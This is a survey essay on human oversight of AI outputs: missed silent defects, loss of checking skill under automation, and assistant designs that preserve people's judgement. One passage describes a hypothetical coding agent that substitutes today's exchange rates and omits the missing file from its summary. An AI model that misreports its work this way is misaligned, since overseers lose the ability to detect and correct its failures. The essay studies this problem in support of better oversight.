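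After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better aimed and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. Because they improved this much after seeing their failures once, many of them probably had some ability they hadn't been using, although they had also had time to get used to the tasks.

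A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the difference remained after they adjusted for the task, but they call it suggestive. If it holds up, a mostly reliable agent would be hard to supervise, because each success would reduce the caution that the last failure produced.

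### When an agent's report leaves out a problem

Outside the laboratory, whether a person can see a problem often depends on what the agent reports. An engineer who can't read everything an agent did starts from its summary. Suppose the agent needs exchange rates for past dates, can't find the file with them, and uses today's rates instead. She knows where to look if the summary mentions the missing file. Otherwise, the substitution hides a failure that would have been visible.

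Dissanayake and colleagues cite research on real coding agents in which some failures arose from a mismatch between what developers intended and what the agents reported. Their own experiment didn't test what happens when an agent leaves a problem out of its summary, but the difference they found between visible and silent defects is a reason to expect that people would miss more errors in that case. An omission is also harder to doubt than a false statement, because there is no claim to check. The engineer would have to ask what the agent should have needed and whether it could have had it, which again depends on her knowing the work.

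### A case where help worked

AI help doesn't always make people poor checkers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested AI help on a task American courts badly need help with in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, the company that bought the debt can ask the court for a default judgment. Court staff then have to check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, they have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

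The researchers audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted such a judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, 10% asked for too much money, and 32% needed corrections first.

They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. Each student judged seven requirements in each of 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. For every requirement, the assistant gave a recommendation, a short explanation and quotations from the files, with links to the highlighted passages.

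Students working alone judged about 88% of the requirements correctly, and students with the assistant about 94%. The assistant's own recommendations were right about 93% of the time. Students who had it also needed 26% less time per requirement. The next table treats valid cases that students rejected as false alarms:

| What the defect called for | Cases with a defect | Alone: caught, false alarms | With AI: caught, false alarms | d′ alone, with AI |
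|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the request | 11 | 73%, 18% | 82%, 9% | 1.5, 2.3 |
| Reducing the amount | 18 | 61%, 7% | 94%, 9% | 1.8, 2.9 |
| Correcting the paperwork | 44 | 86%, 31% | 89%, 18% | 1.6, 2.1 |

There were few defects, but in every row students with the assistant were better at telling faulty cases from valid ones, rather than just more suspicious or more lenient.

These are errors in the paperwork, but the assistant also made errors of its own. Judging by its accuracy, roughly 100 of its about 1,400 recommendations were wrong. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of these. Still, on the requirements the assistant got wrong, students who used it tended to give slightly fewer correct answers than students who worked unaided. This loss was much smaller than the gain from the assistant's correct recommendations.

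The assistant's higher accuracy therefore explains part of the contrast with Shi and colleagues' results. Their models were right on only about two-thirds of the items because they chose tasks that models find hard. When an assistant is right 93% of the time, even people who defer to it too much will usually gain accuracy. So the students' higher average accuracy doesn't by itself show that they were checking the assistant, and the number of mistakes they caught is better evidence.

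The nature of the task probably explains much of the rest. If a complaint gives the date of the last payment, the date is on a particular page, and the assistant showed the student that page, so checking the answer was quicker than finding it. No page settles whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, so a rater who doubts the model can only weigh its explanation against her own judgement. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers also did better when they could see the evidence, though adding the AI's verdict didn't help them further. The law students saw both the evidence and the AI's recommendations, and nobody has tested whether they would have caught more mistakes without the recommendations.

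The experts in the *EduPanel* study, who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, were in a similar position. The researchers told them to verify the ratings and used only planted errors that someone could confirm from the video. Given one planted error and one sound rating, there was a 77% chance that an expert agreed less with the error, compared with 50% for random guessing. The experts could often tell the two apart, but being able to check an answer doesn't guarantee that people will reject it when it's wrong.

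Links to evidence don't help people notice what the assistant overlooked. If it quotes a payment date from page 3 and misses a conflicting date on page 40, the student who follows the link will find that the quotation is accurate. To find the other date, she has to know that dates in such files sometimes conflict and be willing to go through the rest of the file.

Without an assistant, a court may check requests less well than an unaided law student with a checklist and ten minutes. The Los Angeles court had rejected none of a sample of 92 requests, although six had defects serious enough to prevent judgment. An assistant could help a good deal there even if staff defer to it too much. But the students used it for only one session, soon after training, and Worledge and colleagues note that people may come to rely on it more over weeks or months. The researchers plan to follow the court's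 staff for a year, long enough to see whether they still open the cited pages after the assistant has been right hundreds of times.

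## Why would an organisation let checking skill lapse, and how much must it keep?

An organisation can let checking skill lapse without anyone being careless. If a court's AI assistant has been right hundreds of times, the court might question paying staff to practise without it. Practice takes hours that staff could spend clearing cases, and the court may never need the skill that practice preserves.

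### Two sources of evidence

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of an organisation's choice between keeping its checking skill and letting it lapse. It defines verification capacity as the organisation's ability to detect a specified error without its usual automated checker.

Suppose the error is a refund converted at the wrong day's exchange rate. The evidence that a piece of code contains it comes from simple tests that anyone could run (B), from the trained skill of the staff (K) and from the automated checker (G). The model measures all three in units of d′ squared, because the squares add up when the sources are independent:

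d′² = B + K + G

When the checker fails, G drops to zero. The organisation holds its false-alarm rate at 5%, and its detection rate follows from d′:

detection rate = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

Here Φ is the inverse of z, so it turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false-alarm rate.

Skill decays by 15% per period in the main illustration, and practice or training can replace what is lost. Training and missed errors both cost money. Practice does too, because people do work that the AI would have done faster. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost over the long run. It knows that skill decays and that the checker will sometimes fail, and it pays for all the damage its missed errors cause. The model therefore leaves out two familiar explanations for lost skill, that managers don't see it coming and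 that somebody else bears the cost.

### Why a better checker makes skill less valuable

Suppose B is 0.25, as in the illustration, and a training course would raise the staff's skill from 1 to 2. The formulas give the benefit of the course beside different checkers:

| Checker | G | Detection, skill of 1 | Detection, skill of 2 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or failed | 0 | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
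| Less informative | 2.25 | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| Intermediate | 6.25 | 86.3% | 89.8% | 3.5 |
| More informative | 16 | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

The course is very useful without a checker and nearly useless beside the best one, which leaves few errors for people to find. Gan and Gan express this with m, the chance of missing an error while the checker works:

∂²m / ∂K ∂G > 0

The condition means that extra skill lowers m by less as G rises. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of skill reduces errors while the checker works. Training that was only just worth its cost is then no longer worth buying, so the organisation trains people less. It still values skill for the periods when the checker fails, but those periods are a minority.

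The condition can fail when the limit on false alarms is very strict. The staff may then have so little evidence that they can flag almost nothing, and extra evidence from one source makes extra evidence from another more useful. With a limit of 1%, for example, the first unit of skill adds 8.0 points of detection without a checker and 9.1 points beside a weak one (G = 1). In the model, skill and the checker reinforce each other like this only if the limit is below about 2.3% and the staff and checker together detect fewer than half of the errors, so it doesn't happen with good checkers.

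The formula adds the sources together, so it leaves out a more important exception, which is that some tools make expertise more useful, as when software displays a pattern that only a specialist can interpret. A better tool of that kind could give an organisation a reason to train its staff more. Adding the sources is also wrong when the staff and the checker tend to miss the same errors, because the staff's skill then contributes less than the formula implies.

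### What happens when the checker fails

Gan and Gan work out what three organisations would do if they differed only in the quality of their checker. After a long spell without failures, they look like this:

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection, checker working | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
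| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| More informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker drops all routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the staff detect 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that untrained people would detect.

Buying the better checker was still sensible. Over a long history that includes failures, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weakest misses 15.0%. But the first organisation's misses are concentrated in the failures, when it misses 41.3% of errors and the second misses 23.0%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm missed errors do during failures, so the average miss rate isn't enough to decide.

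All these figures are illustrative, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the decay rate, the costs and the pattern of failures, in which the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time. The colonoscopy and pilot studies are consistent with the model but don't test its mechanism. The direction of the effect follows from the stated condition, but its size could be very different in a real organisation.

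The quick recovery in the last column is especially doubtful because the illustration assumes that new training starts to take effect in the next period. A skill that takes years to learn would come back much more slowly.

During a failure, an organisation can also catch more errors by flagging more work. If the organisation with the best checker lets its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, its detection rate rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no change in its staff's skill (d′ stays at about 0.85). Out of 1,000 items with 50 errors, its staff would catch about 25 errors instead of 11 and wrongly flag 190 correct items instead of about 48. This works if the organisation can hold the flagged items until the checker is back, but less well if the same staff have to decide at once which of the 215 flags are real.

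### How large a reserve?

An organisation could require a minimum level of checking skill, such as enough to detect half of the errors whenever the checker fails, instead of minimising its average costs. In the illustration, this adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers, because their owners already keep enough skill. It adds about 15% with the best checker, but the total is still less than half of what the organisation with the weakest checker pays, so an organisation can afford both a better checker and a required minimum. The minimum can also be set without estimating how often a rare failure will happen, which an organisation can seldom learn from its own history.

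The staff must have the required skill when the checker fails, and also keep enough of it until new training takes effect. Suppose the task requires a skill of 1, staff lose 10% of their skill per period, and training that starts when the checker fails first counts four periods later. If the staff start at exactly 1, their skill at the four decisions before help arrives is 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, so they fall short from the second decision on. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, they need to start with

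1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372

This assumes that checking by hand during the failure doesn't maintain the staff's skill. If it does, they can start with less. If people already in training add 0.2 at the second decision, the starting requirement falls to about 1.15. The requirement rises quickly with a longer wait for new training, reaching about 3.2 if that training first counts after twelve periods.

Skill here is measured in d′ squared, so the result can be converted to a detection rate. With the illustration's baseline and a 5% false-alarm rate, staff must be able to detect about 60% of errors when the checker fails in order to still detect 50% at the fourth decision.

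The reserve depends on how long a checker is out at a time, not just on its average availability. Suppose a period is a week. A checker that is out one day in five and one that is out for ten weeks in a row each year are unavailable for about the same share of the time. But the first requires a skill of 1, because it always returns before much skill is lost, while the second requires the full 1.372.

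### Measuring the reserve

To use this calculation, an organisation needs to know how much skill its staff have, how fast they lose it and how long training takes. Gan and Gan propose planting known errors among verified items and having staff check the mixture without the automated checker. The staff's skill is their d′ squared minus the score of people without the training. Repeating the test after months with little practice shows how much skill remains, and training records show how long new staff take to become competent.

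Two further tests can reveal problems with the checker and the way people use it. The first compares the staff's gain from using the checker with the checker's own score. In the illustration, the staff with the intermediate checker have a d′ of 1.645 alone and 2.993 with it, so their squared d′ rises from 2.71 to 8.96. This gain of 6.25 equals the checker's own squared d′. If real staff gained only 4, they and the checker might be noticing the same things, or the staff might be deferring to the checker instead of combining its evidence with their own. The second test scores the checker alone on fresh cases. If its score falls, it has begun to fail silently, perhaps because the work has changed.

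The tests have to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 correct items, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is precise enough to show that a team is far below its target but not to detect the loss from a single period. Gan and Gan present all this as an unvalidated proposal. They also suggest introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing over time how well the teams detect faults without it, which would show whether the tool causes the decline.

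### An accounting firm that forgot how to do the work

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a firm where nobody had made such a calculation. The northern European firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept other companies' books. In 2008, it introduced software for fixed-asset accounting, which tracks how buildings, vehicles and machines lose value. This is difficult because tax and accounting rules treat the loss differently, and the differences build up over the years. The software tracked these differences and produced finished tax reports. It followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

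In 2015, managers decided to replace the firm's old software with a general accounting system that couldn't do the same work. Some months after the change, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures, because the old software had always done it. "We kind of didn't even know", one accountant said. The firm had to call in consultants from the software company to find the errors and correct the reports. It then made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

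Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with two feedback loops. In one, an individual accountant finds the task burdensome and leaves it to the software, which makes no visible mistakes. She no longer follows what the software does, keeps up with tax law or checks its reports. As her skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives her more reason to leave it to the software.

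In the other loop, the software saves time and nothing seems to go wrong, so managers see little reason to insist on training, and the accountants pay still less attention. As a safeguard, one accountant at the firm attended outside courses and taught the others. But nobody tested what the others had learned, and one of them recalled tuning out during the sessions. The accountant who knew the most left soon after the firm dropped the software.

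The firm had a problem with never-skilling as well as deskilling, because two of the accountants had joined at about the time the software arrived and had never learned the harder cases. It would have been hard to distinguish the two problems by reading the firm's reports, which were correct for seven years.

The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people. Most of them were recalling past events, and only four had experienced the loss themselves. The researchers did not test anyone's skill. They came across the case by chance during a broader study of automation, so it can't show how common such losses are.

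The firm's experience exposes a weak point in the reserve calculation, which assumes that the organisation recognises the failure. The firm knew that the software was gone, but not that a necessary step had gone too, and it did not begin retraining for months. In the earlier example, a delay of three periods before training starts would raise the required starting skill from 1.372 to 1/0.9⁶, or about 1.88. Even that much skill would help only if staff were using it, and people who trust a checker that has silently stopped working may not be looking for errors at all.

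### Who pays for the lost skill?

Other economic models make different assumptions about what human skill is for. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) considers workers who are less productive than the AI and take over when it fails. Involving them in the work lowers output today but builds their skill for later. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its output is when it works) from its reliability (how often it works).

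If workers can't leave, a firm that expects a more reliable AI invests less in their skill, because it will need them less often. Expecting a more capable AI doesn't change its investment, because the workers' skill makes no difference while the AI is working. In Gan and Gan's model, better output alone reduces investment, because people also catch errors while the checker works. This is closer to the position of an overseer, who reviews a working AI's output every day.

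Reliability also takes away practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, workers' skill holds steady if the firm involves them in a share h of the work:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is how fast workers learn, and γ is how fast their skill erodes. With the rates from one of the paper's examples (φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3), the firm has to involve workers in 57% of the work to maintain their skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 86% if it fails 10% of the time. A firm with a more reliable AI therefore has to involve workers in more of the work, although it has less reason to maintain their skill.

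This result assumes that people learn from cases in which the AI fails. *The Institutional Window* (2026) considers what happens if checking correct output is also practice. In its radiology example, people must work through 92% of cases to maintain their skill if checking correct output teaches them nothing, but only 67% if it teaches them half as much as a failure does. The paper argues that the true value is close to zero, citing the mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled radiologists. But that experiment measured deference, not learning, and the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study got better at checking over several rounds. How much people learn from reviewing an AI's correct work is still unknown, and the effort needed to maintain an overseer's skill depends heavily on the answer.

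The person who makes the decision may also leave before its consequences appear. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, compare a manager who expects to stay for about three years with a worker planning a ten-year career. In their example, the manager has the worker use AI for 26% of the work, while the worker would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at 75% of its potential under the manager's choice, compared with 86% under the worker's own. Both choices are sensible over the period each person is planning for. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies the same reasoning to whole organisations, where managers can see the savings on wages but no account records the lost capability.

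Workers' ability to change jobs may instead give firms a reason to maintain checking skill. Singh and colleagues find that firms that can't compete on pay may involve skilled workers more to attract them, since people value jobs in which they learn. This might preserve checking skill even if the firm never planned a reserve. But when workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less if workers can leave, because they lose part of what they paid for whenever someone does.

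### When is it reasonable to let a skill go?

*What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting firm's manager still thought the software had been highly beneficial. He may have been right, but nobody has compared the gains from seven years of faster work with the losses from the painful period of relearning that followed.

An organisation needs little or no reserve of a skill it can do without until help arrives. If the AI reviewer breaks down, the online shop can suspend foreign-currency refunds for a few days. A hospital can postpone a routine examination but not an emergency operation. A second automated checker can replace part of the reserve, provided it doesn't fail at the same time or miss the same errors. Outside experts can too, if they come quickly enough. The accounting firm's consultants repaired its reports, but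 a firm that relies on its supplier for this is in a weak position when they next negotiate a price.

In Caosun and Aral's model, full automation is best when the AI alone produces more than the worker ever could, even though the worker loses the skill completely. Their examples are data entry and standard letters. This test is reasonable for production but insufficient for oversight, because an AI can outperform every member of staff on average and still make errors that one of them would have caught.

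How much skill an organisation must keep also depends on what its staff are responsible for. Few people mind that drivers of automatic cars can't change gear by hand, but the accountants were legally responsible for reports they no longer understood. An organisation that gives up a skill should at least stop naming people who lack it as the safeguard.

The organisation should also consider how hard the decision would be to reverse. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models many workers who copy their more successful peers. In the model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave people relying on it after the advantage has gone, because by then they have lost the skill that would make going back worthwhile.

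An organisation can let most people lose a skill without losing it altogether. The shop doesn't need every engineer to know where refunds go wrong, but it needs more than one who does, as the accounting firm found when its only expert resigned. Even if the shop can suspend refunds during a breakdown, it first has to find out that the AI reviewer has stopped catching errors. The planted-error test would show this, but someone has to know enough about refunds to plant the right errors.

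## Which assistant designs preserve the user's skill and judgement?

An organisation would need less separate training if people kept their checking skill while working with the assistant. The online shop could try to preserve its engineer's skill by changing what its AI reviewer shows her, and when. The reviewer could show its verdict at once, withhold it until she has given her own, or only point her to the relevant code and the refund policy.

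A good design would help her catch the AI reviewer's mistakes while she uses it and leave her able to review code well without it. A design can do one without the other. For example, a tutor that never makes mistakes might teach her a lot about refunds but give her no practice in doubting it. Most experiments measure only one of the two outcomes, and many compare one assistant with another rather than with no assistant.

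### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two tutors built on GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or laptops. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, with a guided tutor, or without AI. The guided tutor gave hints but not answers, and teachers had supplied it with the solution and common student mistakes for each problem.

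The table shows average scores, calculated from the working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

| Group | Practice, with any AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28% | 32% |
| Free chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Guided tutor | 65% | 32% |

In practice, students with the free chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had used the free chatbot scored 17% lower than those without AI. Students who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those without AI, and a difference of more than about three percentage points in either direction is unlikely. The hints therefore prevented the harm, but students learned no more than they would have from their textbooks.

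The likely reason is that hints left students with part of the problem to solve, whereas the most common message to the free chatbot was "What is the answer?" But the free chatbot was also wrong about half the time, while the guided tutor had the solutions, so the trial can't show how much each difference contributed. Bastani and colleagues found little sign that the chatbot's mistakes had misled students on the matching exam problems, so they blame copying. But on problems the chatbot always got right, they estimate a loss of only 3.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

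The practice scores suggest that students handed in many of the free chatbot's mistakes, even though they had their textbooks beside them. On problems the chatbot always solved correctly, students using it scored an estimated 36 points higher than students without AI. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, they scored about 9 points lower than students without AI. The guided tutor rarely made mistakes, so we can't tell from the trial whether its users would have noticed them.

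Its main drawback was that teachers had to write solutions and list common mistakes for every problem. That is feasible for a maths course, but nobody can supply the correct answer in advance for each new piece of code an engineer reviews.

### Who decides when help arrives

A hint can still come too early. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani that tested whether chess players should choose when to get help. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* that the 216 players belonged to chess clubs, had trained for at least a year and could earn bonuses of up to $150.

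All the participants practised against a chess program set to their level. At critical positions, the program alerted them that there was a best move to find, but did not show it. After they moved, the program confirmed their choice or explained the move they had missed. According to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the software, the only difference between the two randomly assigned groups was that one had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

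Players without the button improved by 64%, and players with it by 30%. Knowledge at Wharton reports that tests some weeks after the training still showed a difference, but doesn't give its size.

The button harmed learning most when players used it in positions that were difficult but within their reach. It did little harm in trivial or hopeless positions, presumably because players had little to learn there. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer practice games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing fewer would by itself have reduced a 64% gain to about 49%, so the lack of practice probably explains only part of the difference.

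The trial had no randomly assigned group without AI. Glessmer reports that both groups improved more than players who had not taken part, but people who join a 12-week course may be keener to improve. The alerts may also weaken players' ability to notice when a position deserves extra thought. Nobody alerts them in a real game, and an overseer likewise has to know when to look harder. The trial can't show whether alerts have this effect, because both groups had them.

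A system can also adjust which problems it gives users instead of how much help it gives them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools. Students whose problems an algorithm matched to their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. Everything else was the same for both groups. A system can therefore sometimes keep people working at the edge of their ability without withholding help.

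Simply making people wait for AI help may not work, either. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text before a test they took without AI. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and some had only the text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, students with the tutor throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to wait (p = 0.066) and were the only group to reliably outperform students without AI.

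Students who had to wait had less time to use the tutor and sent a burst of long messages as soon as it became available, while the others used it gradually as they read. These students also had no exercise to hand over, unlike participants in the maths and chess trials. They could ask the tutor about the text, but it couldn't take the test for them. Withholding help may matter most when the help can replace the work a person needs to practise.

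### Why people ask for the answer anyway

The chess players knew the button was bad for them. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said using it reduced their sense of accomplishment. Yet their requests rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last.

Pressing the button to reveal one move saves a player effort now and makes hardly any difference to her skill after 12 weeks. The same is true of each later press, so she can make a series of reasonable choices and end up with much less practice than she wanted. An engineer with a queue of changes and a verdict one click away faces the same temptation, and her employer may also reward her for clearing the queue.

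*Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models the use of AI as a problem of self-control. A researcher can choose a project with a reward now or one with a larger reward later. AI helps an unskilled researcher succeed but prevents learning by doing. If resisting temptation takes effort, having AI available can make her worse off even if she never uses it. In some cases, though, the model predicts that AI leads people to acquire more skill.

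One of the chess results fits the idea that people may prefer not to have the option. When the researchers asked players with the button what training they would choose in future, the largest group, 40%, chose no tips. Glessmer thinks they wanted to remove the temptation, though some may have found the tips annoying.

More motivated players lost less from having the button, but stronger players lost no less than weaker ones. Senior engineers may therefore need a restriction as much as juniors do, even if they are better at catching a particular mistake.

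The maths students who had used the free chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Telling them about the results might have helped. The chess players already knew, so a warning would probably have changed little for them.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think at the moment of decision. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. People looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time and explained its suggested replacements.

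Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. A second group had to answer first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion, a third had to wait 30 seconds for it, and a fourth had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace. The figures for cases where the AI was right are estimates from the published averages.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong |
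|---|---|---|
| None | about 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | about 72% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | about 67% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing functions recovered nearly half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion, but people were still much less accurate than those who had no AI. The three versions did not differ reliably from one another.

Calculated in the same way as for Shaw and Nave's puzzles, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.5. Both values are low, but the increase suggests that some people used the extra thought to tell good advice from bad, rather than just becoming more suspicious. This is probably because someone who already has an answer in mind can compare the suggestion with it.

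A button helped here and did harm in the chess trial because the two trials compared it with different alternatives. A button adds a little effort if people would otherwise see the answer automatically, but if they would otherwise have to find the answer themselves, it lets them avoid that effort.

Participants in this experiment found the forcing functions more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their ratings of trust and of how much they would like to use the system were only slightly lower, and those differences could be chance. Researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that people dislike designs that protect them. The stronger evidence for this claim is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That correlation could mean that effective designs are unpopular, or simply that trusting people follow more bad advice.

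Forcing people to stop and think also seems to help less if they don't enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues measured this enjoyment, known as "need for cognition", and used it to split their sample in half. In both halves, forcing helped people pick the right ingredient when the AI had missed it. On the harder task of also choosing the best replacement, success rose from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed effort, but only from 3% to about 6% among the rest, and the smaller rise could be chance.

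A 30-second wait on each of forty code changes would take the engineer twenty minutes a day, which is acceptable if it prevents serious errors. But she could spend the wait reading her email. Asking for her verdict before showing the AI's is harder to ignore, although she could enter "approve" every time and wait for the AI to object. The experiment didn't test people without the AI afterwards, so we don't know from it whether any of these designs preserves skill.

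### Evidence without a verdict

An assistant can also do the searching and leave the conclusion to the person. Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of presenting their AI fact-checker's work, each with a separate group of raters. The overall result, that people did best with only the search results and selected quotations, conceals how differently the displays affected people when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

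| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | reliably worse than no help |

When people saw only the evidence, they judged more sentences correctly when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. Because each sentence was either accurate or inaccurate, we can calculate d′, a measure of how well people told the two apart. It rose from about 0.85 to 1.18, which means people had become better at judging the sentences, rather than just readier to agree with the AI.

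One reason is that the AI may find the right passage but misread it, and a person who sees only the passage can still read it correctly. Two other displays show that avoiding over-reliance isn't enough. Search results without selected quotations, and two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, did people no harm when the AI was wrong but didn't help when it was right. People may have ignored them.

Wrong verdicts reliably misled people when shown with the AI's confidence, or with its evidence and reasoning, but not when shown alone. The explanations seem to have made wrong verdicts more convincing, although they are supposed to help people spot faulty reasoning. The justifications in Shi and colleagues' lists of candidate answers may have misled people in the same way.

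These results apply to the 280 sentences where the AI was least certain. On the full range of sentences, a different display worked best, probably because following the AI improves accuracy when it is usually right. An employer might therefore show the verdict to get the highest average accuracy, but has more reason to hide it if the aim is for people to catch the AI's errors.

The raters' unaided accuracy later rose, but the improvement can't be credited to the evidence-only version because the returning raters included people who had used all the displays. Nobody has tested whether people who review evidence selected by an AI keep the ability to find it themselves, which the engineer would need to do if the AI reviewer stopped working.

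### Explanations meant to teach

Most explanations justify the AI's answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that also address the mistake a person is likely to make. In the experiment, 628 people chose the best exercise for fictional characters. For Natalie, who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, an ordinary explanation listed the reasons for recommending pilates. A contrastive one explained why pilates suited her better than resistance training, which people might otherwise pick.

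The researchers trained a simple model on choices laypeople had made without help, and used it to find the tempting alternative. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with one kind of help or none, and five more alone. Those given contrastive explanations improved more at choosing on their own than those given ordinary ones, and were no less accurate while they had the AI. Participants seemed to learn less from contrasts with a randomly chosen alternative, although that difference was only marginally significant.

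The explanations probably helped because they addressed what people didn't know. An AI reviewer could similarly tell the engineer that the shop's policy is to use the exchange rate from the day of sale, although today's rate may look right because the payment system supplies it. She could apply that distinction to the next refund.

People learned about equally well whether they saw the contrast immediately or only after choosing an exercise themselves, but they felt more competent and more in control when they saw it immediately. A well-chosen explanation may therefore provide some of the benefit of making people answer first, with less annoyance. To choose one, the designer has to know which mistakes people make.

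The approach could weaken oversight when the AI is wrong. The simulated AI erred on four of the 14 tasks, each time recommending the exercise that people were most likely to choose by mistake. The contrastive explanation then gave reasons to prefer one wrong answer to another. The experiment also tested skill only minutes after people had used the AI, so the gain may not last.

What accompanies an explanation also affects whether people learn from it. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina (2022) in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned from an AI's explanation when it came without a recommendation. They also learned from a correct explanation given after their own answer. But when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation together, they learned no more than people who were only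 told whether they had been right. A recommendation may let people stop reading once they know the AI's answer. If so, answering first can improve the current decision without helping people make later ones.

Trattner's theory is that people learn mainly from checking the evidence themselves, provided that they then receive a correct explanation from another source. They check if the task forces them to, or if they doubt the assistant. The theory represents their view of its reliability as

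perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability they were told to expect, κ is the number of observed verdicts that figure counts for, and m is the number of correct verdicts among the n they have seen. Suppose the shop tells the engineer that its AI reviewer is right 90% of the time, and she gives this the weight of 20 verdicts. After 100 correct verdicts in a row, she will think it is right (18 + 100) / 120 ≈ 98% of the time. By then, the original warning will do little to make her check the reviewer's verdicts.

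A task can require the user to check the AI's work even when she doesn't doubt it. When she reviews refund code, for example, the system could ask her whether the code is correct and which of four changes to the refund policy would change her answer. The AI's verdict on the code doesn't answer the second question, so she has to work out for herself which exchange rate the code uses. This would work only if she couldn't give the question to another chatbot.

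The theory predicts that doubt improves learning only when checking is optional, because people who have to check anyway gain nothing more from doubting. Trattner has simulated this but has not yet tested it in an experiment. The theory also assumes that reading an explanation without checking it teaches little, which may be wrong for beginners, who often learn well from worked examples.

### What remains after days or weeks

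Apart from the chess trial, few trials of assistant design include a delayed test. *AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, compared three versions of the same language model for students preparing for a law exam. One was a plain chatbot, one was instructed to act as an expert tutor, and one placed students in structured scenarios with several AI characters.

On a test taken right after studying, scores rose by 15.7 percentage points with the plain chatbot, 18.5 with the tutor and 22.8 with the scenarios. Only the difference between the scenarios and the plain chatbot was statistically significant. Students wrote about the same amount in all three versions, but those in the scenarios exchanged many more, shorter messages. Having to respond at each step may have kept them reasoning, though the number of messages a student sent hardly predicted how much they learned.

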